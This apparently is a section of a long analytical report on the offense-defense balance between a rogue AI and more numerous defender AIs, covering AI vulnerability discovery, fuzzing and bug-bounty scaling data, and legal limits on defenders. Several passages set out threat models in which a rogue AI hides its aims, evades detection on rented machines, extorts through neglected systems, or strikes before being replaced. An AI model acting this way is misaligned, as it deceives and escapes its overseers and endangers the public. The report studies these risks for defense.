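Even if the theorem applied perfectly, the rogue would keep about 1% of the influence, which could be enough to do serious harm. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the harm a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to others. He gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but today is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger.

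Barak measures intelligence roughly in units of compute and divides it among attackers, defenders and everyone else. As long as defenders have far more than attackers, Barak expects order to survive, as it does now despite criminals and terrorists. The safe ratio could change, since better AI might help attackers more than defenders. But Barak argues that AI can't multiply an attacker's power without limit, and that one very large attack is harder than many small ones that do the same total damage. If this is right, N, the multiple of defensive work the defenders need, is finite, though it could still be more than 100.

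### What defenders have that a rogue lacks

The contest is also asymmetric in ways that favor the defenders, who own the systems under attack.

A software company can search its code for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more than attackers from powerful models in the long run, partly because defenders can fix flaws before new code ships, though it thinks attackers could have the advantage at first. Suppose the company found and fixed 950 of the 1,000 flaws in the example program before release. If defenders outnumbered the rogue 100 to 1, the rogue would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 50 first.

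The best evidence that defenders can search on this scale comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, one release in April 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw that automated tools couldn't find. Mozilla found no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't, so defenders can now look for all of them cheaply.

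Mozilla didn't say how many of the 271 vulnerabilities an attacker could have used. Firefox is also a favorable case for defenders, with a strong security team and updates that install automatically for most users. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

Defenders can often see more of a program than an attacker can. Flaws are easier to find in source code, the version of a program that people write and edit, and companies that sell closed software keep it private. Schneier expects AI to become good at finding flaws in the finished product, which would reduce this advantage. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, so a program can't get the full benefit of both secrecy and many outsiders searching for flaws. Secrecy should help most with custom programs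 that outsiders never get to copy.

Defenders also have the logs, and an intruder usually can't tell which of its actions looked suspicious. Barak points out that someone misusing an AI model has to get past its refusals only once but has to avoid detection every time. An intruder must likewise avoid detection with every action. If each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the intruder, 1,000 actions would expose it 63% of the time. If extra AI workers read the logs more closely and doubled the chance per action, this would rise to 86%. Closer monitoring means more alarms to investigate, but Barak sees that as a question of how many resources to spend.

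Finally, defenders' fixes add up over time. A patch denies the flaw "to attackers forever", as Schneier puts it, so the rogue's collection of exploits becomes less useful. This holds only where someone installs the patch. Many older devices have nobody to update them, and some can't accept updates at all. Defenders can protect these devices by blocking attacks before they arrive, but they have to keep doing it for as long as the devices are in use. Attackers can also use stolen passwords or trick people, which no code fix prevents.

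### Claims to test

For 100 to 1 to be a winning lead, the following claims would have to hold:

1. More searching keeps finding flaws at budgets well above 100 million tokens, and defenders find the flaws a rogue would find. Researchers can test the second part by having separate teams search the same code and comparing their results.
2. Many instances of an ordinary model can find what a few instances of a better model find. This matters if the rogue has the better model.
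3. Adding instances shortens the whole process from discovering a flaw to installing the fix. If it shortens only the search, much of the work must happen in sequence.
4. People can check AI findings and patches about as fast as the AI workers produce them, or can safely leave some unchecked.
5. Defensive work reaches neglected systems as well as popular software. The number of known flaws still open on small organizations' machines would be one measure.
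6. A unit of compute buys at least one hundredth as much defense as attack. Tests on networks with active defenders, in which researchers vary each side's budget, could measure this.
7. The AIs on the defenders' chips do what their operators ask, and the defenders notice the rogue early enough to use their lead.

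## The case that better and faster models beat more models

In an April 2026 post titled *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work*, antirez argued that finding software flaws differs from mining Bitcoin because a model can search forever and still miss a flaw. The post was a reply to Breunig's comparison of the two, which assumes that anyone who keeps guessing will eventually succeed.

### When extra runs stop helping

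Two runs of the same model on the same program will usually differ, because a model picks its words partly at random. One run might start with the code that reads network messages, and another with the code that checks passwords. But a program has a limited number of states, and a model has a limited number of sensible ideas about them, so after enough runs, new ones mostly repeat what earlier ones tried. From then on, antirez argues, the model's intelligence limits what it finds, and the number of runs hardly matters.

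The example in the post is a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that it comes from three facts about how OpenBSD handles messages from other computers:

- The code checks only one end of a range of numbers that the other computer sends.
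- It compares numbers in a way that gives wrong answers when they are extremely far apart.
- A later step assumes that a certain list is not empty.

Each fact is normally harmless. For example, the later step fails only if two contradictory conditions are both true. But the missing check lets an outsider send a number so far out of range that the faulty comparison makes both conditions true, and the machine crashes. Someone who notices only one or two of the facts has no good reason to report a flaw.

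When antirez tried weaker models on this code, they sometimes mentioned the missing check and the faulty comparison but could not explain why the two were dangerous together. In antirez's view, they were matching the code to familiar types of flaws. Somewhat better models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false claims but still couldn't find the real problem.

A November 2026 test on the core code of Windows supports the claim that weaker models run out of new bugs to find sooner. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), one weaker model found 18 new bugs with its first budget, 6 with a second budget of the same size, and 1 with a third. The strongest model still found 43 with its third.

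### The chance that many runs find a flaw

Let p be the chance that one run finds a particular flaw. A run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, M runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^M, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^M

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on math problems and on attempts to get past models' safety rules. On each problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

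The security researcher Sean Heelan measured p in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). Heelan gave three models the code around a known flaw in Linux and ran each 100 times. OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

For Sonnet 3.7, p was about 3%. A single run would almost certainly miss the flaw, but 100 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it.

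If p for Sonnet 3.5 was exactly zero, the formula gives zero for any M, so 100,000 instances would do no better than one. Heelan's test can't prove that p was zero, though. If p was 0.1%, 100 runs would find nothing about 90% of the time, but at least one of a few thousand runs would probably succeed.

A very small p can be as bad as zero in practice. If it were one in a million, a 95% chance of success would take about 3 million runs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20 per run, and at that price 3 million runs would cost $60 million. (Anthropic made about 1,000 runs, but p for the OpenBSD flaw wasn't 1 in 1,000, because it assigned different runs to different files.)

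Suppose the rogue makes 10 runs on a program and the defenders make 1,000, with the same model:

| Chance that one run finds the flaw | Rogue's 10 runs | Defenders' 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 8% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defenders' larger number of runs matters most in the middle of the table, because both sides find the easiest flaws and neither finds the hardest.

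### How much better a model has to be

The formula also shows how much better the rogue's model must be to cancel the defenders' lead in runs. When p is small, the chance of success is roughly M × p, so defenders with 100 times as many runs can make up for a p that is 100 times lower. If the rogue's p is more than 100 times the defenders' p, the rogue is more likely to find the flaw.

Gaps that large exist between models, at least on hard tasks. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6, an earlier model, to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. If both models had the same number of attempts, Mythos was about 90 times as likely to succeed, which would nearly cancel a 100 to 1 lead.

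The gap was much smaller on easier work. Carlini and colleagues also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the resulting crashes by severity. Mythos caused somewhat more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 at the two least serious grades. It reached the most serious grade, full control of the program, ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. Running a weaker model more times can easily make up a twofold gap, but it may not help at all at a grade the model never reaches.

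### Can weaker models find the OpenBSD flaw?

After Anthropic described the OpenBSD flaw, several groups tested whether other models could find it. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, reports on five models in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), with eight runs each. None found the complete flaw when they had to read the whole file. When they were shown only the function that contains it, Opus 4.6 connected all three facts in one of eight runs.

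The security company AISLE got a very different result with GPT-OSS-120b, the small open model that antirez had recommended to readers who wanted to see a weak model fail. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that the model explained the whole flaw in a single attempt once AISLE had isolated the relevant code. Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompt described how the flaw works.

According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a third company, Vidoc, found that Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes his own attempt to reproduce the discovery in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). In his system of cooperating agents, Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, and Opus 4.6, with some help from him, confirmed it by crashing a test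 machine. Provos concludes that the quality of the model "sets the floor" for what such a system can do.

These tests suggest that antirez was wrong to say weaker models can never find the flaw. The same model can have a p close to zero on a whole file and a useful p on one function, so p depends on what the model reads as well as on its ability. Defenders with 100,000 instances could therefore examine all the functions in a 10,000-function program at once, using a separate run for each. Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

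But the people running these tests already knew where the flaw was. Splitting up the code would also work less well for a flaw spread across several functions.

False alarms are another problem for Fort's argument. AISLE gave six models a function from another operating system, FreeBSD, after developers had fixed a flaw in it. Three still reported a flaw in every run, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. On 10,000 functions, a model like those three could raise thousands of false alarms, which a better model or a person would have to sort through.

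### Copies that make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but copies of one model had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calculates how this limits a group of agents that all judge the same evidence. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then m agents provide as much information as this many independent ones:

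m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

With a correlation of 0.1 between instances, the rogue's 1,000 instances are equivalent to 9.9 independent judges and the defenders' 100,000 to 10.0, so the defenders gain almost nothing from having a hundred times as many. Asking many copies whether a login looks suspicious could reach this limit quickly. Searching for flaws is less affected, because one success is enough and different copies can search different code.

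### Speed when each step depends on the last

A rogue could also win by being faster, even if its model was no smarter than the defenders'. Much of a break-in is a chain of decisions, each depending on the result of the one before. An intruder tries a password, sees which machine it opens, searches that machine and chooses where to go next.

Suppose a break-in takes 500 such decisions and the model writes 1,000 tokens for each. At 30 tokens per second, an instance needs about 4.6 hours. At 300 tokens per second, it needs 28 minutes. If a rogue instance is that fast, slower defenders who trace its path can't catch up by adding investigators, because tracing is also a chain of steps. (Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, covers jobs in which only some of the work is a chain.)

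In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern argues that AIs may become much faster than people without becoming much smarter, and that a small lead in speed can give a disproportionate advantage in a contest. A trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most trades. A robot hand with a fast enough camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by reacting to what its opponent is about to play.

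However, the speed of a large model has limits. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post, estimates that a chip of that period needed about 200 large multiplications in a row to produce one token. Each took around 100 microseconds, so a token took 20 milliseconds and a conversation could run at no more than 50 tokens per second.

Companies have since started selling extra speed. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a version of Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offered up to 2.5 times the normal speed on its leading model. An earlier OpenAI service was about 15 times as fast as normal, but Goedecke points out in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that it used a smaller, less capable model. None of these services would give the rogue a tenfold lead in speed at equal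 quality, although Dean's forecast for AI 2027 described future chips that could.

Defenders can buy speed too, and they probably have more money and better hardware. One commenter on the 2024 post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI, predicted that an escaped AI without specialized hardware would be so slow that it would be "effectively dead". Another replied that speed wouldn't help if the rogue used a trick that the defenders' AI couldn't understand, because that AI would then fail "again and again, very fast". In that case p is zero, so running more copies wouldn't help either.

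The argument from speed is therefore strongest against defenders who run only slow instances and keep no chips for fast ones.

### A few very capable workers before many

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies assumed that a human-level AI would take little compute to run. Greenblatt questioned this in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, written around the end of 2024. The first AIs to outperform top human experts might need a great deal of compute for each task, in which case few could run at once.

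Greenblatt's rough calculation starts from OpenAI's spending on compute, about $5 billion that year. If spending tripled every year for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour. A top expert costs perhaps $300 an hour, and Greenblatt supposes that an equally capable AI would at first cost ten times as much, or $3,000. The company could then run 5,000 of them at once. Each would work about four times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of about 20,000 experts.

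Greenblatt expects this period to be short, perhaps three months or less, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. If the number of AI workers grew 50-fold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million. But by the time expert-level AIs were cheap, heavy spending could buy a smaller number of AIs far better than any human expert.

This pattern should help defenders if they have the same model as the rogue. A rogue with 1% of the company's compute could do the work of only about 200 experts. But the pattern helps the rogue if it is the newest model and the defenders have only older ones. Access can then matter as much as compute, which fits antirez's prediction that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win". When Anthropic first released Mythos to selected companies and developers, most other defenders had to use weaker models.

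### When numbers still help

Even if antirez is right about saturation, running more copies helps when both sides have equally good models. A rogue with the same model as the defenders can find few flaws that they can't, and the defenders can exhaust the model's ideas about a program 100 times as fast. Saturation then favors the defenders if they fix the flaws they find before the rogue reaches them.

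Numbers also help with jobs that split into independent pieces, as long as each piece is easy enough for an ordinary model.

### Predictions of this view

Several predictions distinguish this view from Breunig's:

- A weak model's total number of finds should level off below a stronger model's, however much more anyone spends on the weak one. If extra runs eventually close the gap, Breunig is right.
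- Some flaws that depend on several facts should stay out of reach for weaker models even when they examine a program function by function. A fair test would use flaws that nobody has published, so that no one could pick out the right function in advance.
- Adding copies of one model should help less than adding the same number of runs from different models, because copies share blind spots.
- In exercises with live attackers, a few fast instances should get further than many slow ones that cost the same, and adding slow defenders should do little to stop them.
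- Break-ins should become more common when attackers have a better model than defenders, even if defenders have much more compute.

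## The case that defenders cannot put their larger workforce to use

If the defenders' 100,000 instances are trustworthy and run a model as good as the rogue's, both views described so far imply that the defenders should do well. Some writers on AI safety and computer security think the defenders could still lose, because other people would let them do far less work than their instances could handle.

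### Defenses that need permission

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that good people will use powerful, well-behaved AIs to stop bad people's AIs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* that this fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI behave well. He had already made a broader objection in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can work out for itself how to do nearly anything a person can.) This objection applies even if the defenders have as many capable AIs as they like, because many useful defenses depend on other people's permission or cooperation, or on intrusive actions that lawful actors will not take.

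Together with his later posts, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Sooner or later somebody will build an AI that acts on its own and seeks power ruthlessly, by accident or on purpose.
2. Keeping it from spreading means changing machines and organizations all over the world, and the defenders control only some of them.
3. Some owners will refuse to cooperate, others won't answer, and governments will be slow to overrule them.
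4. AIs that do what lawful operators ask will respect those refusals.
5. The rogue will ignore them.

Suppose defender instances find a flaw in a hospital's server that the rogue could exploit. They could break in and fix it within minutes, but breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, even when done to help. So they write to the hospital and wait for it to respond, which would take just as long with twice as many instances.

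This limits M, the factor by which the extra compute multiplies the defensive work done. Suppose 10,000 jobs would help stop the rogue, but the defenders have permission to do only 2,000 of them. With 1,000 instances, they finish 1,000 jobs in the time available. With 100,000 instances, they have the capacity for 100,000 jobs but can do only the 2,000, so M is 2.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, a June 2025 post, Byrnes uses "free energy" to mean opportunities that a power-seeking AI could use and that nobody has yet taken. Examples are chips that nobody has hacked, secured or rented at a high price, and people whom nobody has manipulated or protected from manipulation. Christiano had suggested that trustworthy AIs could use up these opportunities before a rogue arrived. But some of them, such as threatening people with a biological weapon, are open only to a rogue that doesn't care about human welfare.

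Byrnes doubts Christiano's suggestion mainly because he expects a new kind of AI to go from nearly useless to far beyond human ability in two years or less, which would create new opportunities much faster than anyone could use them up. Even if weaker AIs had already spread around the world, a much better one would still find opportunities they had missed.

This part of the argument depends on a prediction that language models will never reach that level and will remain ordinary productivity tools. The prediction has become harder to believe since the attack on Hugging Face and Mythos's discovery in OpenBSD. The argument about permission doesn't depend on it, because the hospital can still ignore the letter however slowly AI improves.

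Byrnes thinks defenders would do better with AIs that act on their own judgment. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he contrasts these with "helper" AIs, which do what people want. Autonomous AIs could develop technology and copy themselves without waiting for anyone, so they would be closer to a match for a rogue AI. Helpers are also limited by users who may not listen to them. Someone with mistaken beliefs might never ask an AI for its opinion, or might replace it with a more flattering one. But with autonomous AIs, people would lose control of the future and could only hope that the AIs' values were good.

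Commenters on the post replied that helpers could be very independent too. One imagined them doing the equivalent of many months of research without consulting a person, while other AIs watched them and people checked perhaps 1% of what they did. Another argued that if people approve only the key points of a big plan, a fully autonomous AI has no real competitive advantage. These are good answers to the worry that supervision makes helpers slow, but they don't deal with refusals from outsiders, such as the hospital, who never agreed to the plan. Byrnes says that he is no expert on this question, that reasonable people can disagree, and that he has seen little work on it.

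### What the law allows each kind of defender

A July 2025 post, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, makes the legal part of this argument more precise. An AI that follows its operators' wishes has to obey the law because the operators do. What it may do then depends on which kind of organization runs it:

- A security company can protect its clients' systems but has few legal options outside their servers.
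- Police have wider powers, but only after someone breaks a law, and only on their own state's territory.
- An army can act abroad, though other countries may treat this as an act of war. It usually can't act against its own citizens.
- A security service can work in secret, at home or abroad, and risks escalation if anyone finds out.
- An AI that runs the state, or closely advises its leader, can do whatever the constitution permits. It would have to be extremely trustworthy, and voters might not accept it.

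A rogue AI could exploit gaps in defenders' legal powers. Police in one country couldn't follow it to servers in another, and they would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power legally, for example by persuading people. The law also gives weight to the wishes of an AI's owner. A company that has lost control of its AI will probably agree to a shutdown, but if the owner doesn't think the AI is dangerous, or wants it to take over, perhaps only the police could act.

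The Hugging Face attack was an easy case in this respect. Hugging Face owned the machines under attack, and OpenAI owned most of the machines the attackers ran on, so neither needed an outsider's permission to act. Even so, rules hindered the defenders when commercial AI models refused to read the attack logs, while the attacking agents faced no such refusal.

### Systems that nobody updates

In *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, writes about owners who might welcome a fix and still not install it. He expects Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies to help the hundred largest American firms, but not county water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts or small-town electric co-ops. Many of these run software that nobody has time to patch, and he predicts that it will stay unpatched for years.

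Blank thinks defenders will be limited by their institutional capacity for change, meaning how fast an organization can alter the software it runs, rather than by budgets or access to models. Bank of America could bring in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found, while a water utility may have one person who looks after its computers. An AI worker could do much of what a contractor does, but it would need a login, a way to test its patches, and a manager willing to take the billing system offline for an afternoon.

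Organizations are similarly slow to adopt AI itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing an AI method from adopting it widely, which is slow where safety is at stake and may require changes to firms, social norms and laws. A hospital that is slow to install patches will probably also be slow to adopt an AI worker that installs them.

Blank argues that delay does more harm over time because the side that puts AI to use faster gains an advantage that doubles every four months. By that estimate, a response that would have matched the attackers in April 2026 would be eight times too slow a year later and 64 times too slow after two years. Blank gives no data for the four-month figure or for how long small organizations take to install fixes. He hopes that a new generation of AI defenses will eventually restore the balance.

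His article is about human attackers, and a rogue AI might gain less from small systems than they do. A water utility has no AI chips, so the rogue couldn't run on its computers. It could still use them to hide its traffic, and it could use its access to the utility to threaten people. Neglected systems therefore matter most if the rogue wants to extort or disrupt. If it mainly wants to grow, it has to get into data centers, whose owners are more likely to have security staff.

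### Choosing the moment and staying hidden

The rogue also decides when the contest begins. It can wait for a bad moment for the defenders, choose a weakly protected target, and send all its instances there, so that it outnumbers the defenders on duty even though they far outnumber it overall.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes two ways a rogue AI could attack. In a "blitz", a newly escaped AI attacks power grids, banks and communications, and uses the chaos and blackmail to gain time and resources. In the slower version, an AI makes itself useful throughout the economy while hiding its aims and gathering resources, then strikes once people can no longer resist. Either attack could succeed through a single field, such as engineered diseases, even if the defenders did well in the others.

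In the slower version, defenders lose much of the value of their larger workforce because nobody assigns it to the contest. Until someone raises an alarm, most of the chips that could run defender instances are busy serving customers. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* endorses the prediction that an AI would make many small, secret moves, none of them threatening enough to unite people against it. The war over the planet that Cold Takes imagined required AIs to outnumber people, but a hidden rogue could do a great deal of damage long before that.

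A majority also can't usefully copy concealment, which is a problem for Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Even if the side with 99% of the resources wants to strike first, *The strategy of “copy P2′s strategy” is a good strategy* points out that the side with 1% will probably have begun by hiding. The defenders would gain little by hiding in return, since their companies and data centers have known addresses.

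A rogue AI's ability to hide depends partly on how much hardware it needs. Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of the new kind would run on about one gaming graphics card, in which case watching large data centers would do little to find it. Today's models need more, though 1,000 instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up only about a quarter of a rack. OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, which suggests that hiding may not take great skill.

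### What the rogue has to do in the meantime

Critics of this view answer that a hidden rogue AI risks exposure if it grows and falls further behind the defenders if it stays small. METR's finding that agents could not hide a sizeable deployment supports this reply, but those agents were inside AI companies, where investigators had good records. A rogue AI on rented machines abroad would be harder to find.

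The rogue AI may not get to choose when to act either. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that a model whose developer will replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. An early, badly prepared attempt is more likely to fail, and it would warn everyone else.

People can also prepare before a rogue AI exists. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* treats the present as the opening of the contest, when defenders can make many moves unopposed. Because defenders act lawfully, they can also raise money openly, hire staff, broadcast warnings that people will believe, and get help from the authorities. A rogue AI has to fake or steal most of these advantages.

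Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to scenarios in which only the attacker becomes faster. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. Government offices that still use pen and paper would not stay that way in such a world. This objection is strong where defenders are slow because the work is slow, as at a utility with one technician. It is weaker where owners are unwilling, since a landlord can refuse the filters but the AI building factories does not need anyone's permission.

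In an emergency, governments could let defensive AIs install fixes without owners' permission, or shut down suspect machines in any data center within their borders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* accepts that looser rules would help but warns that they could themselves be dangerous, and hard to pass unless the public understood the threat. A visible attack would make the threat much easier to understand. If the rogue stays hidden, governments have no such reason to act, so the argument that defenders are held back by needing permission is strongest in that case. The disagreement is then about whether a rogue can become too strong to remove without setting off an emergency.

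### Testing the view

Blank wants governments and security companies to run exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, and to time how long each organization takes to put a needed change into use. Measurements like these could test much of the case:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Small organizations stay unpatched even when AI labor is plentiful | Hospitals and utilities that receive free AI maintenance install fixes about as fast as large firms |
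| Defenders lack permission more than workers | In exercises, defenders with ten times the instances and the same legal powers do much better |
| Emergency powers come too late | In rehearsals, governments grant new powers faster than a rogue could spread |
| A rogue can grow while hidden | Investigators find test agents on rented machines before the agents have multiplied |
| Surprise can outweigh numbers | Attackers who choose their own time and target do no better than attackers whom the defenders expect |

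## Whether more searchers keep finding new flaws

Researchers have measured the search for vulnerabilities better than any other part of defensive work. They have recorded the effects of adding machines, people or AI agents to the search, so it is a good place to start testing the three views.

### How a search divides

Splitting a fuzzing job across machines takes almost no effort, because each machine can test its own copy of the program without waiting for the others. AI workers can divide a search by each taking a different file, as in Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD. Programmers call jobs that split this easily "embarrassingly parallel".

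A group of 100,000 instances can do about 100 times as much searching as a group of 1,000, but it won't necessarily find 100 times as many flaws.

### The cost of each new flaw

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the number of discoveries grows with the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Each program in one group of 25 had at least one known vulnerability, so they could measure how long the fuzzer took to find one.

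They recorded when each find happened and, instead of running extra machines, divided the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if several machines had shared the work perfectly. Real machines would do somewhat worse.

Adding machines greatly sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities that one machine would have found anyway. In the group of 25 programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But when the time was fixed at eight minutes, going from 1 machine to 32 found only about four more vulnerabilities, or roughly one for each doubling.

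Continued searching finds new flaws more and more slowly because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. Suppose a program's easiest flaw causes a crash on one input in 2, the next on one in 4, the next on one in 8, and so on. A fuzzer that has tried n inputs has probably found every flaw that shows up more often than once in n tries. After about 1,000 inputs, it has found 10 flaws. After 2,000 it has found 11, and after a million it has found only 20.

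Real programs can have many flaws at each level of difficulty. If c is the number of flaws that each doubling of the search turns up, then:

extra flaws from X times as much searching = c × log₂(X)

In the running example X is 100, and log₂(100) is about 6.6. A hundredfold lead is worth between six and seven doublings.

Finding the same flaws, unlike finding new ones, speeds up in proportion to the number of machines. If a search takes a million inputs in total, 100 machines can split them and finish in a hundredth of the time one machine would need.

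The rule for new flaws depends on how their difficulty varies. If every flaw were equally hard to trigger, ten times as many machines would find most of them. Böhme and Falk's measurements fit the doubling pattern closely on most programs. Among the exceptions, 64 machines covered no more of the network tool Wireshark in 45 minutes than 8 did, and progress on the library libxml2 suddenly sped up when the fuzzer ran for much longer.

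Other work supports this. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code fuzzers reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and an earlier finding that the number of bugs found rises in proportion to the code reached.

The machines also have to share what they find. Many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 of these in parallel without sharing saved inputs, the fuzzers did little better than 32 that didn't build on earlier inputs at all. Defenders who work for thousands of separate employers could lose part of their lead in the same way.

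### What 100 to 1 buys in a search

Suppose each doubling of compute finds 10 more flaws in a program, and the rogue's search would find 100. With the same tool and 100 times as much compute as the rogue, the defenders would find about 166, which looks like a small gain for so much more compute.

But the defenders only need to find the flaws the rogue will find, and extra machines let them do that faster. A search that takes the rogue a year would take the defenders less than four days.

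The formula also gives the number of flaws that the rogue finds and the defenders miss. If the defenders have done 100 units of searching and the rogue does 1, the two together have done 101. The rogue's contribution is whatever the last unit adds:

flaws only the rogue finds = c × log₂(101/100) ≈ 0.014 × c

With c at 10, the rogue can expect to find 0.14 flaws, which gives it about a 13% chance of finding at least one. With c at 100, it can expect to find one or two. To keep the expected number below one, the defenders' lead has to be more than about 1.4 times c. A lead of 100 to 1 is therefore enough for a program with few flaws but not for one with many.

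Where each side searches also matters. If both sides spread their instances evenly over 1,000 programs with c at 10, the rogue would expect to find more than 140 flaws that the defenders missed, spread across many programs. If the defenders spread out evenly and the rogue put all its instances on one program, it would search that program ten times as much as they did, and could expect to find about 35 flaws there that they missed.

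Böhme and Falk describe a case that favors the defenders more. Google fuzzes its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose these machines stop finding bugs, so Google uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer would then find at most five more. By the formula above, an attacker with 25,000 machines would have about a 1% chance of finding one.

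All of this assumes that both sides use the same tool. Security engineers who read the study replied that a better fuzzer helps more than extra machines. One said that a fuzzer that knows a program's input grammar reaches more code with a fraction of the compute. A rogue AI with a better method could therefore find flaws that the defenders' larger search missed.

Google's large-scale fuzzing has kept finding bugs for years. Böhme and Falk report that it found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, the project that covers open-source software, had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). New projects joined during those years and programmers kept writing new code, so we can't tell from these totals how quickly the bugs in any one program ran out.

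### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known claim for having many searchers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people look at a program, every flaw will be obvious to one of them. His claim is more hopeful than the fuzzing results because people search in different ways, unlike copies of a fuzzer.

Bug bounty programs, in which organizations pay outsiders who report flaws in their software, offer a way to test whether more searchers keep finding new flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programs on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many organizations. The number of bugs found in a program grew as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. Twice as many researchers came with about 2.1 times as many bugs, with no sign of diminishing returns.

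Each researcher's finds did taper off. By the paper's estimates, a researcher's chance of finding a tenth bug in a program is little more than a quarter of the chance of finding a fifth. Rewards rise for later bugs, but not enough to make up for this, so researchers move to newly launched programs. The rate of finds in a typical program falls by about a quarter each time the program's age doubles.

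Maillart and colleagues explain both results by proposing that each researcher brings a particular mix of skills and habits, so a newcomer sees what others overlooked, while someone who has already searched finds it hard to think differently. They advise organizations to recruit new people rather than try to keep those who have done well.

The figure of 1.10 probably overstates the support for the many-eyes claim. The data record rewards, so people who searched and found nothing may not appear in them. If everyone counted found at least one bug, the number of bugs must keep up with the number of people. Programs with more bugs to find may also attract more researchers.

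An extra instance of an AI model is probably more like extra hours from the same researcher than like a new researcher, because copies of one model had the same training. Defenders could get more from 100,000 instances by using several models and giving them different tools and instructions. A rogue that runs a single model has fewer ways to vary its instances.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

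A bug collision happens when two searchers independently find the same vulnerability. The higher the collision rate between defenders and attackers, the more of the attackers' exploits defenders will disable by finding and fixing flaws. If collisions are rare, the two sides are mostly finding different flaws, and most of the attackers' exploits will keep working.

Two studies gave very different answers about how often separate searchers find the same flaw. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had access to a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all of which used zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no public fix). They checked how many of these flaws other people later found and made public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties reported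 the same serious flaw to the software maker before the fix came out.

| Study | Flaws examined | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 zero-day exploits held by one group | 0.9% within 90 days, 5.8% within a year, 40% over 14 years |
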